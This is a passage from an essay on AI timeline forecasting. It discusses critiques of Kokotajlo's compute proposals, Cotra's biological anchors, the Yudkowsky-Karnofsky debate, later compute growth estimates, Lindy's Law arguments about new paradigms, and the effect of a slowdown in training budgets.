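One reviewer of the post complained that the sketches describe each project's inputs but not its results. Nobody knows whether fifty thousand generations would be enough, and nobody had tried the much smaller search that GPT-3's budget would have allowed. Later events have partly answered the complaint for Amp(GPT-7), since today's agents are a modest version of the same idea and can do work that takes people hours.

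Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Neuromorph in particular. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's figures, each neuron takes 1.2 million operations a second, so simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take

302 × 86,400 × 1.2 million × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That cost about $3 at the time. Shah asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm if the method would work for a human brain.

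Kokotajlo answered that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so the genome may specify each one individually, which it can't do for billions of neurons. Shah pointed out that even a worm a hundred times harder would cost only $300. He expected the project to fail on some unspecified detail, such as how to connect the senses to the simulated brain, and thought that searching over all such details would soon use up the budget. The worm is good evidence against Neuromorph but has little bearing on OmegaStar or Amp(GPT-7), which don't try to copy biology.

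A former neuroscientist then wrote a longer follow-up on brain-like models, giving a 95% chance that the Blue Brain Project's simulation of the cortex would reach general intelligence if scaled up by 12 orders of magnitude. They argued that the simulation includes so much biological detail that it has probably captured whatever matters. They gave two more abstract kinds of brain model about 5% each. Shah predicted that none of them would work. The 95% seems much too high for a simulation that hadn't yet learned to do any useful task. The former neuroscientist also estimated that one of the abstract models, a network of simulated spiking neurons half the size of the human cortex, would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main doubt about that design is whether the simplified neurons keep what makes a brain work, and more compute wouldn't resolve it.

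Another reader, who worked in aerospace, doubted Skunkworks because engineers often lack the measurements they need to make a simulation accurate. Nobody can compute how fuel sloshes in a weightless tank, for example, without good data from experiments. Kokotajlo largely agreed. Extra compute would not fix this shortage of information about the world, just as it would not supply the missing text for Amp(GPT-7).

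Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written on the risks of advanced AI, was more cautious. He estimated a 65% chance that 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, and a 25% chance that six would be.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Kokotajlo wrote his post after studying *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. Because nobody knew the requirement, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary gives these medians and weights:

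| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
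| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to a model's weights helped. This takes almost no time for a network that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that learns to run a company. Making the horizon a thousand times longer raises the median about 300-fold, and Cotra considered the right horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

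For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a tiny worm. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, close to the median she used. The number is very uncertain, and an earlier estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ran from 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹. Crystal Nights would have to be about a million times more efficient than evolution to fit into 10³⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo thought that breeding directly for intelligence, and starting with large-brained animals, might achieve that.

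The anchors with medians below 10³⁵ have 60% of the weight, but each covers a wide range. Kokotajlo read Cotra's graph as giving about a 50% overall chance that 10³⁵ would be enough. Raising that chance to 80% moves Cotra's median date about ten years earlier, if every probability below 10³⁵ grows by the same proportion (0.8/0.5 = 1.6). The new median then falls where the old chance was 31%, which in her model was soon after 2040.

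### How the date moves

Suppose that raw training compute grows by a factor g each year and that better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor a each year. The waiting time is then

years = log(compute required / compute now) / log(g × a)

If transformative AI needed 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, developers had 12 orders of magnitude to cover from GPT-3. With budgets growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving 3-fold a year, they would cover just over one order of magnitude a year and take about 11.6 years. Without any algorithmic progress, they would take 21.6 years.

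In the table, budgets always grow 3.6-fold, while the other two numbers vary. The gains of 1.3, 3 and 10 a year span most published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Compute required with 2020 methods | Algorithms gain 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 2029 | 2026 | 2024 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2038 | 2032 | 2028 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2047 | 2037 | 2032 |

The earliest date has already passed, so a requirement as low as 10²⁹ and a gain as high as tenfold can't both be right, unless a transformative model exists and hasn't yet had its effect. Otherwise, the choice of algorithmic rate matters about as much as six orders of magnitude in the requirement. A requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP with tenfold gains gives an earlier date than 10³⁵ with gains of 1.3. (The formula treats those gains as the same at every scale, which is doubtful.)

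Cotra got a later date, with even odds by 2052, partly because she expected growth to slow. She capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumed that the price of computing would stop falling after six more orders of magnitude. She also assumed much slower algorithmic progress.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the arrival of general intelligence depends on the compute available, what people know about building minds, and how much compute a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the available compute, but they can hardly measure the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much compute each level of it requires.

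He compared the anchors to predicting that general intelligence will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would accept that prediction, because brains and computers use energy so differently, and he thought they would use computation just as differently. He concluded that the total compute used by evolution can't show how much engineers will need, particularly since engineers, unlike evolution, can have insights. He also expected three decades to be long enough for some big changes of method.

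Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation that commissioned Cotra's report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He treated the anchors as a rough upper bound. If a very wasteful method will work and someone can afford it by 2050, general intelligence should arrive by about then, either by that method or by a cheaper one found earlier. The route developers take therefore doesn't have to resemble any anchor. He also thought computation was a better yardstick than electricity, because AI kept improving as it used more computation and had begun to match insects when it used about as much as they do.

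A bound of this kind holds only if the wasteful method works. Yudkowsky also doubted that it would, and he and Karnofsky disagreed about much the same thing as everyone else in this dispute. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to human size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT would be a strong contender, given decades of improvements.

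The large improvement in language models since GPT-3 supports Karnofsky's view. It doesn't strictly refute Yudkowsky's, because developers have changed parts of the architecture and added reinforcement learning, and nobody has trained the original design at close to the size of a brain. But his suspicion, taken as a forecast of what transformers could do, would have been badly wrong.

Yudkowsky's other argument has held up better. He reasoned that if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would have found better ones by then, so the date should be earlier either way. Karnofsky called it overconfident to expect a new approach to be dominant by 2040. Neither claim has been tested yet, but Karnofsky's bound gets tighter if Yudkowsky is right that people will find methods that need less compute.

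### How much of the trillion developers have covered

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with later events, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data and projections. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's approach had implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox found growth of 10.7-fold. Raw compute alone grew about 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30% a year and Crox estimated had improved by 200%. Cotra had based her number mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

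Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding AI's own contribution to research. With the newer growth rates, Crox got 2030.

The amount of progress since GPT-3 depends heavily on whether algorithmic improvements are counted. If today's training runs take 10²⁶ FLOP, as the *AI 2040* proposal assumes, they are 2.5 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. Six years of 3.6-fold annual growth would make them 3.3 orders of magnitude larger, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies disclose too little to determine which estimate is closer. On these estimates, raw compute alone has covered between a fifth and a little over a quarter of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude.

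If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it increases by 6.2 orders of magnitude in six years, about half of the twelve orders of magnitude. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a faster rate, 15-fold a year, which gives 7.1. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, the total would be 4.0.

Developers may never cover all twelve orders of magnitude with compute alone. One of Kokotajlo's readers calculated the least energy that physics would allow for 10³⁵ FLOP, assuming that each operation erases a million bits. The answer was 2.8 times the electricity the whole world generated in 2022. The million-bit figure is only an assumption, and real chips use far more energy than the physical minimum, but the result suggests that much of the gain would have to come from better algorithms.

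AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so this progress is mild evidence that the requirement is high. Carlsmith's estimates give a 25% chance that six orders of magnitude or fewer are enough, and a 65% chance that twelve are. If developers have now covered six without success, the first 25 points are ruled out, and the chance that twelve are enough falls to 53% (40 of the remaining 75 points). But a transformative model could take years to have its full effect, and what AI systems have learned to do since 2020 is a reason to raise that estimate again.

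Alexander also used recent abilities to test the horizons. He ruled out a horizon of seconds as too short because models can already do many tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can finish. A language model gets most of its training from predicting the next word, where feedback is immediate, and it can still learn to do tasks that take hours. That counts against the long-horizon anchor and so points to a lower compute requirement.

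### How long a new paradigm might take

Alexander doesn't think the forecast depends much on whether transformers are enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he answered people who say that general intelligence needs a new paradigm and therefore must be far off. He counted nine years since the transformer and 16 since modern deep learning began, in 2010. By Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, he expected another advance as large as the transformer in nine years and one as large as deep learning in 16. He gave a 25% chance of the first within three years and a 25% chance of the second within five.

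These numbers follow from a simple assumption. Suppose T years have passed since the last advance, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait for the next one. The wait will last more than t further years only if less than T/(T + t) of it is already over. The chance of that is

P(still waiting after t years) = T/(T + t)

The chance of still waiting after t more years, T/(T + t), falls to one half when t = T, so the median wait is 9 years for the transformer and 16 for deep learning. A 25% chance of arrival means a 75% chance of still waiting, so T/(T + t) = 3/4 and t = T/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning.

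The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3T, which is 27 years for an advance like the transformer and 48 years for one like deep learning. Alexander's argument is therefore a good argument against the claim that a new paradigm must be decades away, but it doesn't show that one is probably close.

History can't test the rule in the usual way. On Alexander's list, 43 years passed between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. A forecaster using the rule in 1968 would have given a wait that long only a 1 in 43 chance, and one using it in 2009 would have given the same chance to an advance within a year. The rule also gives a 1 in 4 chance that a wait will end within a third of the time already elapsed, and this was true for the last quarter of the interval, from early 1999 on. The same would be true of an interval of any length, so the rule, which uses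 no facts about AI, is right on average by construction.

The forecast then depends heavily on which advances count. Alexander's list also includes chatbots trained on human feedback, in 2022, and models that reason in writing, in 2024. If reasoning models were as large an advance as the transformer, only two years have passed since the last one, and the chance of another reaches 25% in eight months. If advances instead arrive at a constant average rate, three large ones in the roughly 70 years since the first neural networks would put the 25% point almost seven years away. Counting the four on his list since 2010 would put it about 14 months away. Three years is a reasonable figure within this wide range.

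The next large advance may also fail to supply what general intelligence needs. If only half of such advances would supply it, a 25% chance that the next one does requires a 50% chance of any advance, which takes nine years instead of three. Alexander expects a growing number of researchers and help from AI to shorten the wait. Both are good reasons to expect faster progress than the rule implies, though they don't help much if researchers all work on the same kind of model.

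### Moving existing compute to a new design

A new paradigm also needs time to develop. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres for this now exist. A laboratory willing to bet on a new design could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

The transformer's history supports this only in part. GPT-3 took about 90,000 times as much compute as the smaller transformer of 2017, three years earlier. But AlphaStar, finished in 2019, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3, so a leading laboratory could already have afforded to train a very large language model by then. None did, partly because laboratories didn't know how to train one and partly because they weren't confident it would be worth the money.

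Chips are another obstacle, as they were for the LSTM. A new design based on attention or large matrix multiplications could use today's data centres almost at once, while one that depends on long chains of small steps might leave most of their hardware idle. A system that learns by acting, as Sutton and LeCun want, would also need environments to practise in, which chips alone don't provide.

Alexander's claim that a laboratory could switch quickly is therefore plausible if the new kind of network resembles the old ones, and doubtful if it doesn't. He admits that companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then scaling to resume where it stopped. The move to reasoning models is an encouraging example because it sustained progress while OpenAI's pretraining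 loss barely changed. But reasoning models still use transformers, so this was about the easiest kind of switch.

### If compute stops growing so fast

Training budgets can't grow 3.6-fold a year forever, and growth might slow around 2030. If spending on the largest training runs stops rising in 2030, and compute then grows only because chips get cheaper, compute would grow about 1.32-fold a year. This uses Cotra's assumption that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years.

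For a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, the effect depends almost entirely on algorithms:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Date with steady growth | Date with a slowdown in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2038 | 2054 |
| 3-fold | 2032 | 2033 |
| 10-fold | 2028 | 2028 |

The slowdown hardly matters if algorithmic progress is rapid, because developers make most of the necessary progress before 2030. If algorithmic progress is slow, the slowdown delays the date by 16 years. The middle row may be too optimistic, because some algorithmic gains appear only as budgets grow. If the gain dropped from 3-fold to 1.3-fold after 2030, the date would be about 2039.

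A slowdown in budget growth would hurt the LSTM far more. While budgets grow 3.6-fold a year, its 62,000-fold disadvantage on the central estimate puts it less than nine years behind. If growth slows to 1.32-fold a year, the delay is about 40 years. The view that an unchanged older architecture could reach general intelligence on an affordable budget therefore depends more than any other on rapid growth in compute.

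If general intelligence needs a new paradigm, the budget matters less directly. The waiting-time rule, which ignores compute, gives a 31% chance of an advance as large as the transformer by 2030 and 50% by 2035. A slowdown could delay such an advance by limiting large experiments, or hasten it by making companies more willing to try other approaches. It would also leave less room to scale up a new design. A design that needed no more compute than the largest runs of 2030 could still succeed quickly, but one that needed a thousand times more would be delayed about 25 years, until chips were cheap enough, unless its algorithms improved in the meantime.
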